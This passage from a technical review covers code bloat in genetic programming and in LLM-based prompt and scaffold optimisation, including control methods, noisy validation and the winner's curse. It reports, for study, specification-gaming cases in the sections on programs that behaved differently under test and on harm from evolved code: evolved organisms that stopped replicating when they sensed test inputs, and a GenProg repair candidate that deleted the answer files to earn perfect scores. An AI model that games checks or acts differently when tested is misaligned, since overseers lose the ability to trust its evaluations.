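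A more direct test is to switch drift off, as Vassilev and Miller did for a three-bit multiplier in 100 runs of ten million generations each. Miller presents the results as evidence that neutral mutations are important for success. Drift can also occur in active code, when a mutation there leaves the score unchanged. Turner and Miller (2015), in *Neutral genetic drift*, found that the benefits of drift in inactive code add to those of drift in active code.

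*Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) proves that accepting ties can speed up a search. The task is to build a circuit that returns "true" only if all *n* inputs are true, using at most *D* gates that each combine two signals. If the circuit lacks one input and every connection of its active gates is already needed, the search has to bring in an unused gate. A search that accepts only improvements needs a single mutation to connect that gate to the missing input, connect it to the rest of the circuit, and route the circuit's signal through it.

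A search that accepts ties can connect a missing input in two stages. It first switches on a gate where doing so changes nothing, for example by combining a signal with an input that the circuit already uses. A later mutation redirects the gate's spare connection to the missing input. Accepting ties lowers the proven upper bound on the expected number of evaluations from the order of *nD*⁵ to *nD*⁴. With the minimum number of gates, a search that rejects ties needs on the order of *n*⁶ evaluations from some starting circuits, while one that accepts them needs at most the order of *n*⁵.

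Spare gates helped in their experiments too, even when the search accepted only improvements. With eight inputs, 17 of 30 runs succeeded within a million steps using eight gates, and all 30 did using 16 or 24 gates. No run succeeded with nine inputs and nine gates. However, ordinary tree-based genetic programming was faster, typically needing fewer than 70 steps with eight inputs, compared with 144 for the 24-gate version.

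Drift is a less convincing remedy when the score gives no guidance. Yu and Miller tried it on four such problems in *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality* (2002) and reported higher success rates in most cases. Mark Collins's *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality* (2005) re-examines the reported successes on a simplified parity problem, where a program must tell whether the number of true inputs is odd or even. Cartesian genetic programming found solutions less often than expected from their frequency among all possible formulas. Drawing random formulas without introns worked considerably better. Collins blamed the redundant representation, which makes the search sample some formulas much more often than others.

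The proof by Dang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In their version of parity, every wrong circuit gets exactly half the cases right, so differences in score can't guide the search towards a solution. They show that the search almost certainly takes exponentially long. The proof covers only circuits with at most about 1% more gates than inputs, so Yu and Miller's approach might still work with many more spare gates.

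The disagreement continues. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) describes neutral drift as still controversial, and *Analysing the Influence of Reorder Strategies for Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2024) says only that keeping inactive nodes "may" improve the search. There is good evidence that unused nodes can become active and useful when the score rewards partial progress, but much less reason to expect drift to find a solution when the score doesn't.

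### Bloat and overfitting

A program overfits when it matches accidental details of its training data and therefore does worse on new data. Bloat could cause this, because a longer program has more room to memorise such details, and the survey states that programs tend to generalise less well as they grow. But it also cites work that found bloat and overfitting to be independent, so eliminating one doesn't necessarily eliminate the other.

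Strictly inert code can't cause overfitting, because it doesn't change any prediction. A program's length is also a poor guide to how easily it can overfit. The formula x + (y − y) + (y − y) is a straight line, despite its length. The shorter formula sin(100x) swings up and down so quickly that, with a suitable number in place of 100, it can pass close to many scattered points. Some researchers therefore measure a program's complexity by how its output behaves, for example by the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate that output.

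Researchers need to measure overfitting separately from size to settle the question. One measure in the survey compares the current program's gap between training and test error with the gap for the best program found so far. Suppose the best program had a training error of 2 and a test error of 3, and the current program has a training error of 1 and a test error of 5. The gap has widened from 1 to 4, so the measure gives 3. The measure's main weakness is that a different split of the data could give a different answer.

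Sara Silva and Leonardo Vanneschi studied the question in 2009 with operator equalisation, a method that controls how many programs of each length enter the population. On drug absorption data, the method prevented bloat, and the smaller programs did no worse on new data than the bloated ones. The extra length was evidently unnecessary, but that doesn't mean it caused overfitting.

Banzhaf and Bakurov's data also count against a simple link. They removed code with small effects as well as code with none, which left trees 10 to 20 times smaller than the originals. The population's average error fell on both training and test data. If the removed code had mainly been memorising the training data, removing it should have raised the training error. But the best programs in each population got worse, so some of the small effects were valuable.

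Very small programs can also fail on new data. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had accidentally presented food and poison in alternating order, so neural networks with almost no connections scored well by eating every other object. The researchers removed this shortcut by randomising the order.

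### Programs that behaved differently under test

Another case that Lehman and colleagues describe looks much more like hidden code becoming active. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with each other. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

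Replication rates stayed level at first, but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but rates continued to rise because some organisms now performed the tasks only sometimes. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

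The code that responded to the test inputs was never inert, so it was not bloat. Without it, a fast-replicating organism would have replicated quickly in the test, and the system would have deleted the organism. The test therefore selected for this code. Ablating the code would have revealed its effect in the test environment, whereas removing a dormant branch has no effect there.

### Harm from evolved code

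The most striking damage in Lehman and colleagues' collection also came from code that raised a score. In one experiment, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate by how close its output came to correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. The deletion did harm as soon as it ran, so the damage didn't depend on inert code becoming active later.

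The proven harms of unused code are mundane by comparison. Ratle and Sebag's method needed several orders of magnitude less memory than standard genetic programming, whose trees kept growing. Evolved programs can also break on inputs outside the training data, but this happens to short programs as well as long ones.

None of these studies traced an unused branch from when it entered the lineage, through when it became active, to the harm it did. In Langdon's runs, crossover did damage when it replaced unused code, but selection worked against the affected programs. Banzhaf and Bakurov had the best chance of finding code that activates on new data, but they found almost no difference when they removed unused code.

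## How is bloat controlled in genetic programming?

A search can limit growth by rejecting large children, making large programs less likely to become parents, changing how crossover picks branches, or shortening the programs directly. Each approach has a drawback, usually extra computing time or the loss of good programs that happen to be large. On one artificial problem, a preference for small programs provably stops a simple search from ever finding the best solution.

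### Size and depth limits

The simplest remedy, which Koza used, is a fixed cap on program size or depth. If a child has too many nodes or levels, the search discards it and copies one of its parents into the next generation. This takes almost no computing time, but someone has to choose the cap before knowing how large a solution needs to be. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* reports a rule of thumb from Poli: estimate the size of the smallest program that could solve the problem and add 50% to 200%.

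A depth limit restricts size only loosely. Many systems allow 17 levels, which can hold up to 131,071 nodes if each operation takes two inputs.

Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, describes a limit on tree depth that can rise during the search. It starts low, usually at the depth of the deepest tree in the first generation. The search rejects any child deeper than the limit unless it is the best program found so far, in which case the limit rises to that child's depth. That child may still contain a useless branch alongside the improvement.

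Silva cites work by Dignum and Poli showing that a size limit may instead speed up growth early in a run, because it increases the number of very small programs, which strengthens crossover bias.

### A penalty for size

Parsimony pressure is any rule of selection that favours smaller candidates. The parametric form subtracts a penalty from each program's score:

adjusted fitness = fitness − *c* × size.

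If *c* is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the search produces tiny programs that give poor answers. The four programs used earlier to illustrate the size-evolution equation show how narrow the useful range can be. Their sizes are 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a current mean of 25. Their fitness values are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the search picks parents in proportion to fitness.

| *c* | Expected mean size in the next generation |
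|---|---|
| 0 | 28.75 |
| 0.01 | 28.57 |
| 0.03 | 28.00 |
| 0.05 | 26.67 |
| 0.06 | 25.00 |

At *c* = 0.07, the 30-node program has an adjusted fitness of 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, so the search can't select it as a parent with a probability proportional to that value.

The right value of *c* also changes during a run. Suppose all four programs later reach a fitness of 3 while their sizes stay the same. Larger programs no longer have an advantage, so no penalty is needed, but *c* = 0.06 would now shrink the expected mean size from 25 to 20. According to the survey, a constant coefficient gives only partial control over average size.

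Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, showed how to recalculate *c* as the run proceeds. With adjusted fitness in place of fitness, the size-evolution equation becomes

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness − *c* × size) / mean adjusted fitness.

The covariance of size with itself is the variance of size, so the top of the fraction equals

Cov(size, fitness) − *c* × Var(size).

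The expected change is zero when this difference is zero, which gives

*c* = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size).

The four sizes differ from their mean by 15, 5, 5 and 15. The average of the squares is 125, and the covariance of size and fitness is 7.5, so *c* = 7.5 / 125 = 0.06.

| Size | Fitness | Adjusted fitness | Chance of being picked, before | Chance of being picked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
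| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 25% | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 25% | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 30% |

The mean of size × adjusted fitness is now 12.5. Mean size times mean adjusted fitness is 25 × 0.5, which is also 12.5, so the covariance is zero and the expected mean size stays at 25.

This value of *c* is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. The search therefore favors programs that do well for their size, and the 40-node program, which has the highest score, is no longer the most likely parent.

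The same algebra can make the population grow or shrink by a chosen amount. For an expected change of *d* nodes, the coefficient is

*c* = (Cov(size, fitness) − *d* × mean fitness) / (Var(size) − *d* × mean size).

To reduce the average program size in the example population by one node, *c* has to rise only from 0.06 to about 0.063. In Poli and McPhee's experiments, the method kept average size close to the target even when the target changed during a run, making programs grow in some phases and shrink in others. But the method controls only the average number of nodes, which could stay at 25 while useless nodes gradually replaced useful ones.

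### Size as a separate criterion

A penalty sets an exchange rate between points and nodes. Other methods avoid this by comparing fitness and size separately.

Lexicographic parsimony pressure compares fitness first and uses size only to break ties. In the example population, it affects only the comparison between the programs of 20 and 30 nodes, which have the same fitness. With tournaments of two, it lowers the expected mean size from 30.6 to 30.0, so the population still grows. The rule matters much more late in a run, when most programs have the same score. It matters little when fitness is a finely graded number such as an average error, because exact ties are rare and an improvement of a millionth outweighs a thousand extra nodes. One variant creates more ties by giving programs with similar scores the same rank.

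Double tournament holds one contest on fitness and another on size. In a common version, the search runs two fitness tournaments and then picks the smaller of the two winners with a fixed probability, such as 70%. For the example population, this gives an expected mean size of 28.5. Even if the smaller winner always became the parent, the mean would still rise slightly, to 25.4. Each parent requires two fitness tournaments and a size comparison, but the search can reuse scores it has already calculated.

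In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, Luke and Panait (2006) added nine control methods to an ordinary depth limit and tested them on four problems. They report that combining a depth limit with a size penalty generally works better than using either alone. Which methods did well depended partly on the problem.

Multi-objective selection treats small size as a second goal. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. The 20-node program dominates the 30-node one because it is smaller and scores the same. The programs with 10, 20 and 40 nodes don't dominate one another, which is a reason to keep all three. This method needs no coefficient, but it can waste effort on tiny programs that solve nothing, because only a better one-node program can dominate a one-node program.

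### The Tarpeian method

Poli's Tarpeian method gives a very low fitness to some programs of above-average size without running them. In the example, if it rejects each above-average program with a probability of one half and gives the rejected programs a fitness of zero, the expected mean size is 23.9.

Most control methods need a program's score before they can act. The Tarpeian method rejects some large programs without scoring them, which saves computation because large programs usually take longest to run. But without scores, the method can't avoid rejecting good programs. In the example, the best program has a 50% chance of rejection. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) later used the size-evolution equation to set the rejection rate during a run.

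### Operator equalisation

Operator equalisation is the method from Silva and Vanneschi's study of overfitting. In the original version, which Dignum and Poli (2008) presented in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, the user had to specify how many programs of each length the population could hold, and a maximum length. The later version that Silva describes sets both automatically in each generation:

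1. Sort the current programs into bins by length, such as 1 to 10 nodes and 11 to 20 nodes.
2. Calculate the average fitness in each bin.
3. Divide the places in the next generation among the bins in proportion to these averages.
4. Create a child in the usual way and find the bin for its length.
5. If the bin has room, accept the child.
6. If the bin is full, accept the child only if it is the best in that bin.
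7. If no bin exists for that length, accept the child only if it is the best program of the whole run, and create a bin for it.

If there are 400 places and four bins with average fitnesses of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the bins receive 50, 100, 100 and 150 places. The method keeps programs small relative to the scores they reach, but the search may have to create and score many children that it then rejects. Silva acknowledges that the method is inefficient.

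Dignum and Poli's crossover bias theory inspired the method, and Silva tested whether the theory explains the method's success. She suspected the method worked because it kept out both the small, unfit children that crossover produces and large children that were no better than existing programs. Two older methods together should do the same. Brood recombination, which keeps only the best of many children from the same parents, should remove the small, unfit ones, and a dynamic depth limit should remove the oversized ones.

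The task was to predict how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream, using 241 molecular measurements for each of 260 compounds. Silva compared 16 techniques, evolving populations of 500 for 50 generations. Each run used a random 70% of the compounds for training.

No combination of the older methods balanced program length and fitness nearly as well as operator equalisation. Brood recombination kept small programs out of the population, as intended, but did little to reduce bloat. This is evidence against crossover bias as the main cause of growth on this task. The test is confounded, though, because brood recombination also increases the amount of search and the strength of selection, as it did in Tackett's experiment.

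Silva then found that a few extremely bad programs had caused operator equalisation to give nearly the same number of places to every length. Suppose three length bins have average errors of 30, 35 and 40, and a fourth has an average error of 10,000. If the search computes fitness by subtracting each error from the worst one, the first three bins get values of 9,970, 9,965 and 9,960, and therefore almost equal numbers of places.

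When Silva gave every bin the same number of places, the programs reached significantly better training scores than with any other technique. Their average length was about the same as with ordinary operator equalisation, and their scores on the held-out compounds were not significantly different. The better training scores may just be the result of more search, since this version also rejected more children. Silva concluded that the method probably works because it keeps searching among short programs even after longer ones have done better.

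### Changes to crossover and code editing

Size-fair crossover chooses the branch it inserts based on the size of the branch it removes. If each inserted branch is similar in size to the one it replaces, removal bias can no longer make the surviving children larger. The restriction may slow the search when progress requires replacing a small branch with a much larger one.

Another operator, called prune and plant, replaces a branch of a tree with a single variable or constant and adds the cut branch to the population as a separate program. *Bloat Control Operators and Diversity in Genetic Programming* (2010) compared several control methods on four kinds of problem. Prune and plant substantially reduced average tree size on all four while maintaining the quality of the final solutions.

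Code editing removes surplus code from existing programs, for example by replacing x + (x − x) with x. It can run before or after scoring, or at regular intervals. Editing takes computing time, and a fixed list of simplification rules will miss some redundancies. The rules must also hold for every input. Replacing x / x with 1 can change the program's behaviour when x is zero.

If the goal is only a short final answer, simplifying the best program after the run may be enough. In Ratle and Sebag's runs of standard genetic programming, the best formula was very small even though most formulas in the population were very large. Controlling growth during those runs would mainly have saved memory and time.

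### When a preference for small programs blocks progress

Neutral drift can bring together parts that are useful only in combination. Lexicographic parsimony pressure, which favors the smaller of two programs with equal scores, can block this because adding the first part makes the program larger without raising its score. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski et al., 2018) proves that this can stop a search permanently.

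The +*c*-Majority problem has *n* variables. A program is a tree whose leaves are positive or negative copies of these variables. It earns one point for each variable with at least *c* more positive copies than negative ones. The search keeps one program at a time and adds, deletes or replaces a single leaf. It accepts the result if the score rises, or stays the same and the program doesn't get larger.

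Suppose *c* is 2 and the program contains no copies of variable 7. Adding one positive copy would make the program larger without raising its score, so the search rejects it, even though adding a second copy would then score the point.

The search could also get a first copy by replacing a spare leaf, one that contributes nothing, since this leaves the size unchanged. But a program that starts with fewer than *n* leaves has no positive copies of at least one variable. Each replacement uses up a spare leaf, and the search never accepts an addition that creates a new one. Kötzing and colleagues show that at least one variable will always be missing, so if *c* is 2 or more, the search never reaches the best score. Allowing it to add *c* leaves at once makes success possible, but the chance of adding the right ones is at most of the order of 1 in *n* to the power of *c*.

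Combining programs solves the problem. Kötzing and colleagues' formula implies that a random tree with *n* leaves scores points for about 6% of the variables when *c* is 2. Different trees score points for different variables, so a large enough population probably covers all of them. Their algorithm repeatedly joins two whole trees, then deletes the surplus leaves. With a population on the order of log *n*, it very probably finds the best solution in a number of steps on the order of *n* log³ *n*, even though selection still favors smaller programs.

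They also give a problem, 2/3-SuperMajority, on which ignoring program size causes failure. A variable earns points if at least two thirds of its copies are positive. It earns 1.5 points if it has one more positive copy than negative copies, 1.75 if it has two more, and 1.875 if it has three more. The program can therefore always gain a little by adding positive copies of a variable that already scores.

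As the program grows, variables that don't yet score collect positive and negative copies at random. The chance that at least two thirds of a variable's copies are positive is 50% with 3 random copies, about 5% with 30, and less than one in ten million with 300. Some fraction of the variables will therefore almost certainly never score unless the search prefers small programs. With that preference, it rejects the useless copies and very probably gets every variable to score. The program can still grow, because lexicographic pressure accepts any extra leaf that raises the score.

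The table includes a third problem, 2/3-Majority, which uses the same two-thirds rule but gives no bonus for larger majorities.

| Problem | Single changes, smaller programs preferred | Single changes, size ignored | Joining programs, smaller programs preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| +*c*-Majority | Fails from a small start | Succeeds in experiments | Succeeds |
| 2/3-Majority | Succeeds | Succeeds in experiments, but more slowly | Succeeds |
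| 2/3-SuperMajority | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

These problems are much simpler than real programming tasks, because the score depends only on counts of leaves and no program is run. The proofs show that controlling size can be necessary for success or can prevent it, but not how often each happens in practice.

Penalizing program size also had mixed effects in experiments with ordinary genetic programming. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Foster (1998) found that an explicit size penalty often lowers average performance. They traced the poor averages to "failed" populations, which obscured the results of other populations that did well under the penalty. The average can therefore mislead someone who is able to do several runs and keep the best. Koza also observed that pruning introns in every generation lowers performance,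 which is another reason to avoid removing spare code too early.

### Which causes of growth each method acts on

| Method | Explanation of growth it acts on |
|---|---|
| Size and depth limits | More long programs than short, because the limit excludes the longest |
| Penalties, lexicographic pressure, double tournament, Tarpeian method, multi-objective selection | Any of them, because these methods reduce the advantage of larger programs whatever its source |
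| Operator equalisation | Crossover bias by design, and also the greater number of long programs |
| Size-fair crossover | Removal bias and modification-point depth, and also crossover bias, because sizes spread out less |
| Code editing | Hitchhiking, defence against crossover and removal bias, which all need useless code |

Methods that change selection work against bloat whatever its cause, so we can't infer from their success why the programs were growing. Code editing could provide a better test. If a search removed all useless code in every generation and the programs still grew without improving, that would support Luke's view that growth doesn't depend on introns.

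### Dormant code under bloat control

All of these methods act on a program's size, its score or the form of its code, and none measures the harm the program could do on new inputs. The earlier rule that returns 0 above 60 degrees doesn't affect the training score, because training never includes temperatures that high. Lexicographic pressure therefore favours an otherwise identical program without the rule, whether the rule is a dangerous mistake or a sensible safety cut-off. Any of the selection methods may also keep the rule as a hitchhiker if it arrives with an improvement that outweighs the extra nodes.

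Code editing that uses only valid algebraic simplifications removes only inert code. It can't delete the rule, because that would change the output above 60 degrees, so even a fully simplified program can still contain dormant code.

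## Do the bloat theories apply when a language model does the rewriting?

Most theories of bloat explain growth by where random cuts fall, so they don't carry over well to a language model that reads a text before changing it. Hitchhiking is the main exception, and it may be a bigger problem in prompts than in evolved programs. Rewriting loops also have two sources of surplus that the theories don't cover. Models may tend to add text, and the tests are often too small to show whether a revision is an improvement.

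### Random cuts and deliberate edits

The crossover bias theory depends on branch swaps that conserve total size. A language model doesn't have to conserve length when it combines two prompts, so it can write a child longer than both parents or shorter than either. Many optimizers also revise only one parent. The theory therefore gives no reason for prompts to grow, because there is no steady supply of the short, unfit children that branch swaps create.

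The defence theory depends on changes landing at random, so that some fall on useless nodes instead of useful ones. A model that has just read a failed refund conversation will look for the rule responsible, however much filler surrounds it. If it rewrites the whole prompt instead, each rule has its own chance of coming out wrong, and adding filler doesn't lower that chance. This resembles the simulations in *The Struggle for Existence* where each instruction mutated independently and extra code gave no advantage.

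Luke's theory about the depth of changes applies only to tree structures, so it can't explain growth in a prompt. It could apply to a scaffold's code, but only if an edit's depth still predicts how much harm it does when a model chooses where to edit.

Removal bias also relies on random swaps, although prompts may have a similar asymmetry, because deleting a sentence is more likely to break something the tests check than adding a harmless one. But deletion can also improve a prompt. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, built a search that can only delete words, so it can't produce bloat whatever its selection rule, and it often improved the score. In a pilot study, they cut a popular instruction down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%.

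Langdon and Poli's argument that long programs outnumber short ones requires variable length and selection, and prompt optimization has both. For almost any score, far more long prompts than short ones reach it. But the argument also assumes roughly random sampling, and a language model samples very selectively. Even in genetic programming, growth depends heavily on how the search makes changes. Langdon found in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* that two alternative forms of crossover considerably reduced growth without hurting performance.

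Hitchhiking can happen in any search that keeps or rejects changes in blocks, as a prompt optimizer does with each revision. It can let in harmful sentences as well as useless ones, because the optimizer may keep a revision in which one sentence raises the score by 5 points and another lowers it by 2.

Smaller edits leave less room for useless text to be carried along with useful changes. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes in which the model proposes a targeted change to a program instead of a full rewrite, though typical changes still include whole new branches. A model can also identify useless lines and delete them later, which crossover could do only by luck.

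The verdicts below are inferences from what each theory assumes, not experimental results.

| Explanation | What it assumes | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | The search accepts or rejects changes in blocks | Yes, especially when one revision changes many lines |
| Defence against crossover | Changes land at random, and extra length draws them away from useful parts | Mostly not |
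| Removal bias | Random swaps of branches | Not directly, though deletions may be riskier than additions |
| Modification-point depth | Deep changes in a tree do less harm | Not to prompts, and doubtful for code |
| More long programs than short | Variable length and roughly random sampling | Only in part, because the sampling is far from random |
| Crossover bias | Branch swaps that conserve total size | No |

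### Growth from the rewriter itself

Symmetric crossover leaves the expected average program size unchanged, so programs can grow only through selection. A language model may add more text than it removes, in which case a prompt can grow even if selection does not depend on the scores.

For a loop that keeps one prompt at a time, let *d* be the number of words that a proposed revision adds, with a negative value for a cut. Let *A* be 1 if the loop accepts the revision and 0 if it doesn't. The expected growth per round is the mean of *A* × *d*, which equals

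chance of acceptance × mean of *d* + Cov(*A*, *d*).

The covariance is positive if longer revisions are more likely to pass, and it corresponds to the covariance of size and fitness in the size-evolution equation. The other term, the acceptance rate times the average change in length, has no counterpart in that equation. If revisions add 20 words on average and the loop accepts 40% of them regardless of length, the prompt grows by 8 words per round, or 400 words in 50 rounds. Altenberg's conjecture that variation alone could cause growth did not hold for crossover, but it could hold for language models.

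Some evidence suggests that models tend to add rather than remove. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked several models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose "abba" over "bb". When they asked Mistral 7B to improve summaries, it made them longer in 59% to 75% of cases. But the tendency depended on the model and the task. When asked to make two Lego towers the same height, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. These are toy tasks and old models, so the results show that the mean of *d* can be positive, but not that it usually is in a prompt optimizer.

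### Model-made mutations without selection

The cleanest way to study a rewriter is to accept everything it writes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) did this in *Mutation Without Variation*, using small programs that steer an agent around a grid. At each step, a model received the current program and an instruction to change it, and its answer, if valid, became the next program. Each chain ran for 300 steps. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs.

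Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton to separate changes of structure from changes of detail. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" leaves the skeleton the same, whereas adding a loop changes it. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so more than 93% of its mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain had about 10 skeletons. Ordinary random mutation, starting from the same programs, produced about 143 per chain, even though the researchers limited its trees to a depth of four. One of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

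The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Across 30 repeated chains, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. The number also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single skeleton in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225.

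Gurkan and colleagues measured variety, not length, but their result limits how much the programs could have grown. Two programs with the same skeleton have the same number of nodes, so the programs in a chain with fewer than 20 skeletons can't keep getting longer for 300 steps. Most of these chains therefore can't have bloated the way evolved trees do. This inference covers only one small programming language, and the instructions mostly asked for a change, not an improvement. A model that receives a list of failures may be more likely to add something.

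It isn't clear how selection affects this cycling. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that searches guided by scores also redo work they have discarded.

### Code size under selection

When a loop selects by score, code often gets longer. *Code Evolution Graphs* (Van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) analysed programs from systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites optimization algorithms. In the systems that kept one parent and made one child at a time, the number of names, numbers and symbols in the code rose consistently over the runs, most of all with GPT-4o.

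Some of the extra code may have been useful. On two of the three tasks, general optimization and packing items into bins, more complex programs tended to score better. On the third, finding short routes between cities, simpler programs did better. One system had nearly solved the route task within its first 20 attempts and didn't improve afterwards, while complexity on that task tended to rise with the number of attempts. That looks like bloat, but it is only a correlation, and nobody removed the extra code to check whether it lowered the scores.

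These experiments also don't separate the two terms in the growth formula, because the model was rewriting and the loop was selecting at the same time. To separate them, a researcher could run the same model with the same instruction and accept its revisions at random.

Code got shorter in another case, *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which used a model to write programs that control a simulated system. Raising the budget from 45 to 200 model calls increased the success rate from 40% to 70% and cut the program from 80 lines to 59. The result could be a fluke, since it compares only two budgets on one problem, but it shows that a longer search doesn't always produce longer code.

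### How noisy scores let bad edits in

Langdon's multiplexer runs tested every possible input, so a harmful change always lowered the score. A prompt optimizer has only a sample. With 30 validation examples and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 points.

Suppose a revision lowers a prompt's true accuracy from 75% to 73%. If the loop scores the parent and child on separate sets of 30 examples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, more than five times the real loss. The loop would then pick the worse prompt about 43% of the time, assuming it breaks ties at random.

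Choosing among many candidates adds another error. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten candidates are equally good, the best-scoring one therefore looks about 1.54 × 7.9 ≈ 12 points better than it is.

Scoring parent and child on the same examples reduces the error. As ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, explains, separate scoring mixes up two things: whether the child is better and whether it happened to get easier examples. With the same examples, any example that both prompts get right or both get wrong cancels out. Only the disagreements count. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formula. If *q* is the share of examples on which exactly one prompt is right, *D* the true difference in accuracy and *n* the number of examples, then

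standard error of the difference = √((*q* − *D*²) / *n*).

If the prompts disagree on 10% of examples, which is within the range that Hu and Tang observed, the standard error falls from 11 points to 5.8. The same disagreement rate among ten equal candidates would cut the winner's illusory lead from 12 points to about 6. Here is how often the loop would accept the revision that costs 2 points:

| Acceptance rule | Separate examples | Same examples |
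|---|---|---|
| The child must score higher | 37% | 26% |
| A coin toss settles ties | 43% | 37% |
| The child wins ties | 49% | 48% |

Scoring both prompts on the same examples helps a strict rule most and hardly helps a rule that accepts ties. Even the strict rule accepts the bad revision about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the log shows an average gain of about 5 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,000 shared examples, or about 3,800 per prompt if the loop scored each prompt on a separate set.

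If adding a useless sentence to a prompt changes no answers and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the new prompt ties with its parent on the same examples. A rule that requires a higher score then admits the sentence only as a hitchhiker, alongside a change that raises the score. But if the model's answers vary from run to run, the new prompt can win by luck. With 30 examples and fully independent results, it would beat an equally good parent about 44% of the time.

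### Noise in real optimization loops

ZayxShawn tested this with small Qwen models whose answers varied at random. The loop scored every proposed edit on the same 40 examples and kept any edit that raised the score, although no large improvement was available. On grade-school mathematics problems, it accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run. When checked on 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these edits brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. In a typical run, the largest model gained 13 edits and its accuracy did not change.

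That is good evidence that loops accumulate worthless edits, but weaker evidence that they accumulate worthless text, because ZayxShawn counted edits rather than words, and an edit could also delete or merge instructions.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and checked every candidate on 600 separate examples. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace, so accepting most of them would have been a mistake. When runs reused the same 16 examples to select rewrites, their own final scores were 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

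Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, with 16 validation examples, the gain was 18.8 points by GEPA's own scores, but the real gain was 1.2. These experiments provide little evidence about bloat in the rewriting loops, because Hu and Tang told the model to keep its instructions under 120 words.

Scaffolds have the same weakness. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared automated searches for scaffolds that solve competition mathematics problems. The winning scaffolds scored more than 10 points lower on a later year's problems than on the problems used to select them. The later set was probably harder, but a hand-designed majority-vote scaffold lost only about 5 points. The winners also scored lower than the search had recorded when Gideoni and colleagues retested them on the original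 problems, which suggests that luck influenced the selection.

A lucky score may also slow accumulation. If the current prompt got 90% by luck on examples that the loop keeps reusing, a new candidate has to beat 90% rather than the prompt's lower true accuracy. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in", and it would keep out useful edits as well as useless ones. In their runs, the measured gains of edits accepted against a previously selected prompt were less inflated than a model that assumes fresh examples would predict. This fits the idea but doesn't prove it.

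A validation check can be useful even if it is poor at blocking bad edits. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared loops that always accepted a new prompt with loops that checked it first. On one reasoning task, checking a single candidate against the old prompt did not significantly improve results, but choosing among five candidates did. The benefit seems to have come mainly from more chances to find a good prompt.

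But extra candidates don't always include a better one. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 optimization runs on detecting toxic text in several languages. On average, the highest-scoring alternative in each run seemed to beat the optimizer's returned prompt by 2.1 points. After a correction for picking the best of 5 to 17 noisy scores, the advantage was about zero.

### Predictions for prompts and scaffolds

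If these inferences are right, optimized prompts and scaffolds should differ from evolved trees in several ways:

1. Growth should depend heavily on the model and its instructions. A loop that asks for improvements should produce longer text than one that asks for simplification, even with the same acceptance rule. If prompts grow only when the loop selects by score, the rewriter's own habits are not the cause.
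2. Loops that accept large rewrites whole should carry more removable text than loops that test small edits one at a time.
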